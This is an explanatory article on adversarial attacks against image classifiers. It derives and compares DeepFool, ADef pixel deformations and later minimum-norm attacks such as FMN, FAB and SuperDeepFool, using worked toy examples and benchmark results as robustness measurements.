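# Adversarial deformations of images and minimal-perturbation attacks: the algorithms, how they compare, and what they show about decision boundaries

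## Two ways to change an image: pixel values and pixel positions

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label, even though a person would still give the right one. The alteration can change pixel values, making some pixels a little brighter and others a little darker, or it can move pixels a short distance. Researchers have built algorithms that look for the smallest change of either kind. *DeepFool*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), works on pixel values, and *ADef*, by Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), applies the same idea to pixel positions.

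Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first observed adversarial examples in deep networks, and gave them that name, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that the network AlexNet classified correctly and changed them too little for the eye to notice. AlexNet then classified every one as an ostrich. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon.

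One of their comparisons shows why finding these changes takes an algorithm. On handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, well-chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random guessing is a poor way to find a direction that makes the classifier fail.

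### Scores, gaps and the decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for each label (many papers call it a "logit") and returns the label with the highest score. Alaifari and colleagues write the scores as F_1, F_2 and so on.

Suppose a classifier assigns one of three labels to images with only two pixels, whose values are a and b. Its scores are F_cat = 4a, F_dog = 4b and a constant F_fox = 2. For the image (0.9, 0.4), the cat score is 3.6, the dog score 1.6 and the fox score 2.0, so the classifier predicts "cat", which we assume is correct.

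The score gap f = F_k − F_l is the score of another label k minus the score of the correct label l. It is negative when the correct label scores higher than k, and zero when the two tie. The decision boundary is the set of images where two labels tie for the highest score. In the toy case the boundary consists of straight lines, with cat and dog tied where a = b, and cat and fox tied where a = 0.5.

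| Label | Score | Score gap | Nearest tie with cat | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.6 | −2.0 | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.35 |
| fox | 2.0 | −1.6 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.40 |

Fox has the smaller gap, but the boundary with dog is closer because changing either pixel helps close the dog gap, while only the first pixel affects the fox gap. The distance to the boundary therefore depends on both the size of the gap and how fast it closes as the pixels change. In a real network, the scores are curved functions of many thousands of pixel values, so the nearest point where two scores tie can't be found from a drawing.

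### Changing pixel values

An additive perturbation is an array r with one number for every pixel value, and the altered image is x + r. Two measures of its size are common. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The step from (0.9, 0.4) to the tie with dog is r = (−0.25, 0.25), which has ℓ2 size 0.35 and ℓ∞ size 0.25.

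An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by the full amount at once, so it has to be low to keep the change invisible. Alaifari and colleagues give 1/10 to 3/10 as the usual limits for handwritten digits and 2/255 for photographs, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The pixel values of x + r should also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues included this constraint in their search.

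### Moving pixels

A displacement field τ attaches an arrow to every pixel position. At each pixel, the new image has the value that the original image x has at the tip of that pixel's arrow. The new image is called a deformation of x and is written x∘(id + τ), where id maps each position to itself and id + τ maps each position to the tip of its arrow. Because the arrows point to where the values come from, moving a picture one pixel to the right requires arrows that point one pixel to the left.

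Moving pixels by just one position can produce the largest possible ℓ∞ change in an image. Suppose a row of four pixels is (0, 0, 1, 1), with an edge between a dark half and a light half, and let the arrows be (0, −1, −1, −1). Each pixel after the first takes the value of the pixel to its left, and the first arrow is zero because there is nothing further left to read. The new row is (0, 0, 0, 1), so the edge has moved one pixel to the right. Getting the same row by addition requires r = (0, 0, −1, 0), whose ℓ∞ size is 1, the largest change the scale permits.

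Anyone can see the shift in a four-pixel image. If the same edge runs down the middle of a greyscale photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, the shifted picture looks the same as the original. The ℓ∞ size of the change is still 1, but the ℓ2 size grows to √224, about 15, because one pixel flips in each of the 224 rows. An additive perturbation that changes every pixel of that photograph by 2/255 has an ℓ2 size below 1.8. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) give this mismatch between ℓ2 size and perception as their reason for moving pixels.

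A better measure looks at the arrows. The maximum displacement is the length in pixels of the longest arrow in the field:

‖τ‖_T = max over all pixels (s, t) of ‖τ(s, t)‖_2

For the shifted row it is 1, and for the shifted photograph it is also 1.

Arrows need not end exactly on a pixel. When one ends in between, bilinear interpolation fills in a value by averaging the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the nearer ones. If the arrow ends at (u, v), a neighbour at (u_q, v_q) gets the weight

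(1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

so that a point a quarter of a pixel to the right of one pixel and half a pixel below it takes 0.375 of its value from that pixel, 0.375 from the pixel underneath, and 0.125 from each of the two on the right. In the four-pixel row, half-length arrows give (0, 0, 0.5, 1). An average cannot fall outside the range of the values that go into it, so a deformed image never leaves the 0-to-1 scale and needs no correction afterwards. Interpolation also makes the new image vary gradually with the arrows, which is what lets gradient methods work on τ at all.

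Maximum displacement also has defects, and Alaifari and colleagues call it only a proxy. The arrows (0, 0, −2, 0) turn (0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0, 1) just as the earlier ones did, but with a maximum displacement of 2 instead of 1. Maximum displacement is therefore a property of the field, not a distance between two images. It also doesn't depend on how neighbouring arrows relate. A field of one-pixel arrows that all point left shifts the image harmlessly, while one whose arrows point in haphazard directions scrambles fine detail, yet both have a maximum displacement of 1.

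Any deformation can also be written as an additive perturbation r, the deformed image minus the original. But not every additive perturbation can be written as a deformation. Moving the pixels of a uniformly grey image leaves it unchanged, while adding r can turn it into any other image. The main difference between the two is whether the size of a change is measured by how much the pixel values change or by how far the pixels move.

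A small shift of an image, which makes no difference to people, usually leaves a classifier's label unchanged too, but not always. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, slid the frame around ImageNet photographs by one pixel, in whichever direction did the most harm. The label stayed the same on 86.45% of images with ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and on 93.45% with the larger DINOv2. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, used random whole-pixel shifts in which pixels leaving on one side re-enter on the other, and their baseline transformer, XCiT-Small, kept its label on 91.4% of images. The two tests differ too much for their figures to be compared. Changing nearly all the labels requires a field that moves different pixels by different amounts or in different directions.

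### Two kinds of search

Algorithms that look for adversarial examples are called attacks, even when they are used only for measurement. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into two main families. A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst error it can cause with a change no larger than ε, a limit the user sets beforehand. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

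On the toy image, with perturbation size measured in the ℓ∞ norm, a fixed-budget attack at ε = 0.2 reaches (0.7, 0.6), where cat still scores higher than dog, so the attack fails. At ε = 0.3 it reaches (0.6, 0.7), where dog scores higher, so it succeeds. A minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation size of 0.25.

One reason to run these searches is to measure robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an image as the ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes its label there (0.35 for the toy image). Another reason is security, since a malicious person could exploit perturbed images, although Alaifari and colleagues acknowledge that such images are very unlikely to occur by accident.

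Researchers usually report a classifier's robust accuracy on a set of images, which is the share it still labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. After one run of a minimum-norm attack, they can estimate this for any ε by counting how many of the distances found exceed ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls this the main advantage over fixed-budget attacks, which need a new run for each ε.

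The choice of ε can determine which classifier looks better. Suppose one classifier has distances 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on three images and another has 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4. At ε = 0.1, the first is robust on three images and the second on two. At ε = 0.3, the first is robust on none and the second still on two. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2. They recommend plotting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

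An attack that finds a label-changing perturbation of size 0.5 shows only that the smallest one is no larger than 0.5. A poor search finds perturbations larger than necessary, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

### Gradients, PGD and adversarial training

Most of these attacks, including DeepFool and ADef, need gradients. The gradient of a score lists, for every pixel value, how fast the score changes as that value increases. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient by running the network forward and then propagating derivatives backward through it. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the weights and can at best feed in images and see the outputs.

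An attacker without access to the target network can still build adversarial examples on their own network and hope that they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with six small models for handwritten digits, using examples built on one model to attack another. The error rate on these examples ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a widely used fixed-budget attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the ℓ∞ version. Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the network's loss, the penalty that training tries to keep low. If the step takes the image outside the budget, PGD projects it back to the nearest point inside, and the next step starts there.

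Adversarial training uses such an attack to replace the training images with altered versions that raise the loss, and the network learns to label these correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed change with the highest loss, and the outer problem is to find the weights that make this highest loss low. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes this approach as impractical at the time because finding each example took a lot of computation.

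### The image collections

Most of the test images come from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with ten labels. Alberti (2019), in the slides *Adversarial deformations for DNNs*, counts 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, also with ten labels. The ImageNet competition set has 1.2 million training photographs and 1,000 labels. Alberti lists these at 256 by 256 pixels, but input size varies by network, and the two networks that Alaifari and colleagues attacked take images of 299 by 299 and 224 by 224 pixels.

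One pixel is 3.6% of the width of a 28-pixel MNIST image and 0.33% of the width of a 299-pixel ImageNet photograph, so a maximum displacement that visibly bends a digit can be invisible in the photograph.

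## Computing the smallest additive perturbation

When a decision boundary is flat, a single formula gives the smallest perturbation that reaches it. DeepFool uses this formula on curved boundaries by repeatedly treating the boundary as flat and stepping toward it. Several later methods reuse the formula and find smaller perturbations than DeepFool.

### One straight boundary

Suppose there are only two labels, so that there is one score gap f, and suppose that f is linear, meaning that its gradient w is the same at every image. Adding a perturbation r changes the gap to

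f(x + r) = f(x) + w · r

where w · r multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's entry in w and adds up the results. The gap is negative at x, and the two labels tie when w · r = −f(x).

Many perturbations satisfy that equation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · r is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, and it equals this only when r points in the same direction as w. So a perturbation that closes the gap must have an ℓ2 norm of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and only one has exactly that norm:

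r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

This perturbation is the perpendicular from x to the boundary. For example, a black image with two pixels, (0, 0), might have f = −5 and gradient (3, 4). The squared norm of the gradient is 25, so r = (5/25)(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Adding r raises f by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which brings it to exactly 0.

The best step depends on how we measure size. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change, so once one pixel has changed by some amount, changing the other by the same amount doesn't increase the norm. Raising both pixels by t closes the gap by 7t, so t = 5/7 and the step is (0.714, 0.714). Its largest change is smaller than the 0.8 of the ℓ2 step, although its ℓ2 length is slightly greater (1.01). The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so the smallest step here changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient, giving (0, 1.25).

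Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cover these cases with one rule. The ℓp norm raises the absolute changes to the power p, adds them and takes the p-th root. Each ℓp norm has a dual norm ℓq, with q = p/(p − 1), and Hölder's inequality says that w · r is at most ‖w‖_q‖r‖_p. The distance to the boundary is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖_q, and the step that covers it is

r = (|f(x)| / ‖w‖_q^q) · |w|^(q−1) ⊙ sign(w)

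where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Setting p = 2 gives q = 2 and the earlier formula. For p = ∞, q is 1 and every pixel moves by |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, which is the 5/7 of the example.

### Curved scores and many labels

In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image. DeepFool linearises the gap at the current image x_i, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the gap really were linear, and then linearises again at the new image:

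x_{i+1} = x_i − f(x_i) ∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖₂²

It stops when the label changes and returns the sum of all the steps.

Suppose the gap for a two-pixel image (a, b) is the curved function f = 3a + 4b − a² − 5. At the black image, the gap is still −5 and the gradient is still (3, 4), so the first step is the same as before.

| Image | Score gap | Gradient | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −5 | (3, 4) | (0.600, 0.800) |
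| (0.600, 0.800) | −0.36 | (1.80, 4) | (0.034, 0.075) |
| (0.634, 0.875) | −0.001 | (1.73, 4) | under 0.001 per pixel |

The first step falls short because the a² term makes the gap close more slowly as a grows. The second nearly reaches the boundary, but the gap is still negative, and further steps here bring it closer to zero without crossing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. This overshoot moves the example to (0.646, 0.892), where the gap is +0.09 and the label has changed.

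With more than two labels, DeepFool computes a gap f_k and its gradient for every other label k. It estimates the distance to each tie as |f_k|/‖∇f_k‖₂ and steps towards the nearest one. For the toy "cat" image above, this gives 2.0/5.66 = 0.35 for dog and 1.6/4 = 0.40 for fox, so the step goes towards dog. DeepFool chooses again at every iteration, because a step can change which label is nearest. For other ℓp norms, the dual norm replaces the ℓ2 norm in the denominator.

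For two labels, DeepFool is a version of Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With one unknown, Newton's method replaces the curve by its tangent and moves to the point where the tangent crosses zero. An image has thousands of unknowns but there is only one equation, so the linearised equation has a hyperplane of solutions. DeepFool picks the solution nearest to the current image, a rule that numerical analysts call the normal flow method.

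DeepFool takes the shortest step from the current image each time, but the sum of these steps may not be the smallest perturbation of the original image. In the example, it reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.080 from the black image, while the nearest boundary point, (0.482, 0.947), is 1.062 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore call the algorithm greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

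Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) prove in *SuperDeepFool* that, with two labels, DeepFool converges to a point on the boundary if the gradient stays large enough and changes slowly enough as the image changes, and if the starting image is close enough to the boundary. Their proof doesn't show that this is the nearest point.

### What DeepFool found in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, two each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test set. A lower average means the attack found smaller perturbations.

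They compared it with two earlier methods. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of the kind PGD repeats, changing every pixel by the same amount, ε. The method of Szegedy and colleagues solves a series of optimisation problems that penalise the size of the perturbation.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
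| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

The times are for one image, on a 2015 laptop for the small networks and on a graphics card for the two ImageNet networks. DeepFool generally needed fewer than three iterations. Its perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller than those from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, and it was more than 30 times as fast. For the two ImageNet networks, perturbations of about 1/370 and 1/530 of the image's norm were enough to change the predicted class.

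The comparison with the fast gradient sign method overstates DeepFool's advantage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all the images, choosing the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them, so many images were changed more than was necessary to fool the network. The fast gradient sign method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the ℓ∞ norm, but the table reports ℓ2. When they measured both methods in the ℓ∞ norm on the four small networks, the fast gradient sign perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with roughly four to five times in ℓ2.

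The choice of method could also change the conclusion about a network's robustness. The NIN network was retrained on fast gradient sign examples, and its robustness was measured after each pass through the data. Measurements with DeepFool showed that robustness fell after the first pass. The fast gradient sign method missed this drop and exaggerated the later gains.

### How far DeepFool is from the minimum

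The smallest perturbation ends on the boundary, so any shorter perturbation in the same direction leaves the label unchanged. It also meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient of the gap there. Both properties are easy to check. In the curved example, the gradient at the nearest point (0.482, 0.947) is (2.04, 4), which points in the same direction as the perturbation.

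Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran both checks on DeepFool. Using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the network ResNet-18, they gradually shrank each perturbation and counted how many still fooled the network. The count dropped sharply only when the perturbations had shrunk to about 90% of their original length. DeepFool's 2% overshoot explains a little of the excess length. The rest may come from its last step, which can land well past the boundary.

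For the second check, they computed the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, which is 1 when the two are parallel. DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 on the small network LeNet, but only 0.14 (an angle of 82 degrees) on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on the larger WRN-28-10. Shrinking a perturbation until it only just works removes the excess length but can't correct the direction. Later methods do correct it, by taking into account the distance from the original image throughout the search.

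### Adding a penalty or shrinking the budget

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turns the search into one minimisation. In the form that *TabAttackBench* (2025) gives, it looks for the perturbation that minimises

‖r‖_p + c · z(x + r)

where z is a penalty that falls as the image gets closer to being misclassified, and c sets how much the penalty counts. Because ‖r‖_p is part of the objective, the attack keeps looking for smaller perturbations after it has crossed the boundary, which DeepFool doesn't do.

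Choosing c is difficult. In the linear example, with f = −5 and gradient (3, 4), moving one unit along the gradient adds 1 to the size of the perturbation and takes 5c off the penalty. The sum of the two is therefore smallest at the original image if c is below 0.2, and at the boundary if c is above 0.2. The right value differs from one image to the next, so the attack has to search for c on every image. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, attribute the attack's many steps to this search.

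DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", does not use c. Instead, it sets the length of the perturbation directly, to a value ε that it adjusts during the search. In each iteration, DDN takes a gradient step that makes misclassification more likely and then rescales the perturbation to length ε. If the image is now misclassified, it lowers ε, and otherwise it raises ε. According to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), DDN matches the best ℓ2 attacks of the time in far fewer iterations.

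Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to other norms in their fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack, which repeatedly adjusts the budget and the perturbation.

1. To update the budget, FMN checks whether the current image is misclassified. If it has not yet found any misclassified image, it sets ε to ‖r‖_p + |f|/‖∇f‖_q, which is the length so far plus DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance. After the first success, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ when the current image is misclassified and by 1 + γ when it isn't, and it never lets a reduced budget exceed the size of the best perturbation so far.
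2. To update the perturbation, FMN takes a step that lowers the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. It then projects the result back into the budget and clips the pixel values to the 0-to-1 range.

The number γ shrinks over the run, so that the budget swings less and less around the boundary.

The curved example shows why this finds smaller perturbations. Suppose FMN has reached the boundary at the same point as DeepFool, with a perturbation of length 1.080, and γ is 0.01. FMN then cuts the budget by 1%, to 1.069. DeepFool's direction no longer reaches the boundary within that length, but directions closer to the nearest point (0.482, 0.947) do, so the gradient steps have to turn the perturbation towards that point. If the budget drops by another 1%, to 1.059, no perturbation can succeed because the minimum is 1.062, so FMN raises the budget again.

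FMN also lets the perturbation be shorter than the budget, whereas DDN always stretches it to full length. Pintor and colleagues argue that this stretching hinders attacks under norms that favour changing few pixels, because it stops them from exploring nearby images. They compared the attacks on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, tuning every attack's settings. FMN did about as well as the best existing attacks under ℓ2, and better than existing attacks under ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 (the number of values changed).

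FMN's results still depend on its settings. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) keeps FMN's budget rule and uses an automatic search to choose the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule. In a longer paper on the same method, *HO-FMN* (2024), the attack starts with an infinite budget so that the budget doesn't limit exploration in the first steps.

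### Pulling the search back to the original image

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced FAB, an attack that stays closer to DeepFool's geometry. FAB linearises the gap and chooses the nearest label as DeepFool does, but it handles pixel limits differently and keeps measuring distance from the original image.

For the black two-pixel image in the linear example, the ℓ1 step was (0, 1.25), which makes the second pixel brighter than white. Croce and Hein describe DeepFool as stepping to the hyperplane and then clipping the pixel values. Clipping gives (0, 1), which leaves a gap of −1. FAB instead finds the closest point on the hyperplane that is within the pixel limits. Here that point is (0.333, 1), which closes the gap. For an image with d pixel values, this calculation takes about as long as sorting d numbers. If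 no valid image lies on the hyperplane, FAB goes to the valid image that comes closest to crossing it.

FAB then makes this projection twice, once from the current image x_i and once from the original image x, and takes a weighted average:

x_{i+1} = (1 − α) · proj(x_i) + α · proj(x)

Both projections lie on the linearised boundary, so their average does too.

At DeepFool's second iteration in the curved example, the current image is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto the linearised boundary gives (0.634, 0.875), which is DeepFool's next image. Projecting the original black image onto the same line gives (0.434, 0.965), which is much closer to the true nearest point. FAB moves only a fraction α of the way from the first projection to the second, because the linearisation comes from (0.6, 0.8) and is less reliable further away. It sets α to the current image's distance from the line divided by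 the sum of the current and original images' distances from it, up to a fixed maximum. Here α is 0.082/(0.082 + 1.058), or about 0.07, and the next image is (0.619, 0.881). Its distance from the black image is 1.077, compared with 1.080 for DeepFool's. The adjustment is small in any one iteration, but FAB makes it repeatedly.

FAB continues after it first finds a misclassified image. It records each one it finds, then moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so the next return to the boundary can end at a smaller distance. FAB also steps slightly past the linearised boundary, for the same reason that DeepFool overshoots. At the end, it uses three forward passes of the network to search for the crossing point on the line between the best misclassified image and the original. It can also restart from random images around the original, at half the distance of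 the smallest perturbation found so far.

Croce and Hein tested how much each part of FAB contributes on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Adding only the pull toward the original image improved on DeepFool. When the backward step was also used, FAB did better with the pull than without it for the same number of restarts.

Another practical advantage of FAB over PGD is that rescaling a network's scores doesn't affect it. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the predictions the same, but can shrink the gradient of the usual training loss almost to zero on correctly classified images. PGD follows that gradient and can get stuck, making the network look robust when it isn't. FAB divides the gap between scores by the size of the gap's gradient, so the factor of 100 cancels out, and Croce and Hein prove that the attack returns the same image either way.

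SuperDeepFool makes a smaller change to DeepFool. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues alternate DeepFool's steps towards the boundary with a step that corrects the direction. If w is the gradient of the gap at the current image x_i, the correction is

x_{i+1} = x + ((x_i − x) · w / ‖w‖₂²) w

This keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to the gradient. The perturbation can only get shorter, but the new image may not reach the boundary, so DeepFool has to run again.

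In the curved example, DeepFool stops at (0.634, 0.875), a distance of 1.080. The correction moves the image to (0.419, 0.968), where the gap is −0.05. Running DeepFool from there gives (0.424, 0.977), at a distance of 1.065. One round removes most of the excess over the true minimum of 1.062.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared ways of alternating the two steps on CIFAR-10. DeepFool alone gave a median perturbation of 0.15. One DeepFool step followed by one correction gave 0.13, and one step followed by three corrections gave 0.14. Repeatedly running DeepFool until the label changed and then making one correction gave 0.10, and they call this version SuperDeepFool. They guess that several corrections in a row undo progress towards the boundary. The method works well partly because the decision boundaries of trained networks curve little near the images.

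### The methods side by side

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared seven attacks on ImageNet, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. One of the seven, ALMA, uses a penalty as Carlini–Wagner does but adjusts the penalty's weight during the run. The table gives the median ℓ2 norm of the perturbations and the average number of gradient computations per image. Every attack changed the label on at least 98.8% of the images.

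| Attack | Ordinary: median ℓ2 | Ordinary: gradients | Adversarially trained: median ℓ2 | Adversarially trained: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

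DeepFool's perturbations are more than three times as large as the smallest ones found on the ordinary network and 1.7 times as large on the adversarially trained one. Measuring robustness with DeepFool alone would therefore overestimate it by at least those factors and underestimate how much adversarial training helped. The training increased the median distance by a factor of 4.4 when measured with DeepFool and 8.9 when measured with SuperDeepFool.

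The four best attacks find perturbations of nearly the same size, and a gap between 0.09 and 0.10 could be partly rounding. SuperDeepFool's advantage is mainly that it needs less computation. However, its inventors ran these tests themselves, and the attacks used very different numbers of gradients. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that AttackBench gives every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes.

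The ranking changes on a network that is harder to attack. On an MNIST classifier trained with a method called IBP, ALMA's median perturbation was 1.26 with 1,000 gradients, and SuperDeepFool's was 1.37 with 52. DeepFool's was 5.31, about four times as large as either. Carlini–Wagner changed the label on fewer than 5% of the images, despite using 90,000 gradients on each. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cut ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100, its median perturbation quadrupled.

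### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

The newest general-purpose solver is APGD_min, which Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026. It adapts Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to look for the smallest perturbation rather than one within a fixed budget. APGD_min starts from DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary. Like FMN, it then shrinks the budget towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the budget. At set checkpoints, APGD_min halves the step size and restarts from the best misclassified image so far. It works for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

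Scionis and colleagues pooled APGD_min with six other solvers, including FMN, DDN and ALMA. An automatic procedure then divided 12,000 forward and backward passes per image among them to find the smallest distances on 17 robust networks.

- Under ℓ1, APGD_min received 9,000 of the passes.
- Under ℓ∞, it received 7,500.
- Under ℓ2, it received 2,900. ALMA received 3,000, and the other 6,100 went to PDGD, which updates the perturbation and a penalty weight together. DDN and FMN received none.

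This is good evidence that APGD_min is useful under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but the shares don't rank the solvers by how well each performs alone. The procedure favours solvers that succeed on images where the others do badly, so a strong solver can receive no share if another already succeeds on the same images. The pool also left out DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, FAB and SuperDeepFool, so we still don't know whether APGD_min finds smaller ℓ2 perturbations than SuperDeepFool.

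FMN is still used for ℓ1 attacks, which tend to make large changes to a few pixel values, as in the two-pixel step (0, 1.25). Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks depend on those large changes. They kept the limit on the total change and added a cap on the change to any single value. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, FMN succeeded on 89.7% of images without a cap and on 88.8% with a cap of 8/255. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of 32/255 or less.

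That held only when the attacks applied the cap during the search and could move the change to other pixels. Clipping the finished perturbations to the same cap lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more. As with FAB's treatment of pixel limits, a limit hampers an attack much less when the search accounts for it from the start.

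## Deriving one deformation step

DeepFool's formula uses the score gap and the gradient of that gap with respect to the pixel values. ADef uses the same formula but takes the gradient with respect to the vectors of a displacement field. Tandri Gauksson introduced the method in a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks* (2017), and Alaifari and colleagues published it as ADef the following year.

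### From arrows to the score gap

Fix the image x and another label k, and treat the score gap as a function of the displacement field alone:

g(τ) = f(x∘(id + τ))

A field of zero-length arrows leaves the image as it is, so g(0) = f(x), which is negative. The goal is a small field that brings g(τ) up to zero or above. Linearising g at the zero field gives

g(τ) ≈ g(0) + (D₀g)τ

where (D₀g)τ is the first-order estimate of how much the field τ changes the gap.

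An arrow changes where a pixel reads its value. This changes the value, which changes the gap. By the chain rule, the rate at which the arrow changes the gap is the rate at which the arrow changes the value multiplied by the rate at which the value changes the gap.

The first rate is the image's spatial gradient ∇x(s, t), a pair of numbers that give the change in brightness per pixel to the right and per pixel downward. If the pair is (0.5, 0), an arrow of length 0.2 pointing right raises the pixel's value by about 0.1, and an arrow pointing down has no effect. The second rate is the classifier's gradient at that pixel, (∇f(x))_{s,t}. If this is 6, the 0.1 rise in the pixel's value raises the gap by 0.6.

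Each pixel's new value depends only on its own arrow, so to first order the effects of all the arrows add up:

(D₀g)τ = Σ α(s, t) · τ(s, t), where α(s, t) = (∇f(x))_{s,t} ∇x(s, t)

The sum runs over all pixels. In the example, α is 6 × (0.5, 0) = (3, 0), so the gap rises by 3 for every pixel of displacement to the right.

In a colour image, one arrow moves the red, green and blue values together, so α is the sum of the three products:

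α(s, t) = Σ_i (∇f(x))_{i,s,t} ∇x_i(s, t)

The terms from different color channels can cancel. Suppose red and blue both rise by 0.5 per pixel to the right, and the classifier's gradient is 2 for red and −2 for blue. When the pixel moves to the right, red increases the gap by as much as blue reduces it, so α is zero. An additive perturbation could raise red and lower blue separately, but a deformation moves both channels together.

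Alaifari and colleagues also multiply the sum by 1/(W + 1), where W is the image's width in pixels. They treat the image as a function on a square of side 1, with neighbouring pixels 1/(W + 1) apart, so the factor converts slopes per image width into slopes per pixel. The slopes here are already per pixel, so the factor isn't needed.

The thesis derives this for images that are continuous functions instead of grids of pixels. D₀g is then a Fréchet derivative, which extends the ordinary derivative to functions whose input is a function, here a smooth displacement field. In Alberti's slides, the result is an integral of α · τ over the square, which becomes the sum above for a pixel image.

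Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, use the same chain rule with the training loss in place of the score gap. They call the result the flow gradient and penalise it during training to make a network less sensitive to deformations. To first order, a field can change the loss by at most the size of the flow gradient times the size of the field. Xia and Li prove that this bound is at least as tight as one that uses only the classifier's gradient and assumes the image is as steep as an image can be, because the latter does not account for how steep the particular image is at the pixels where the classifier is sensitive.

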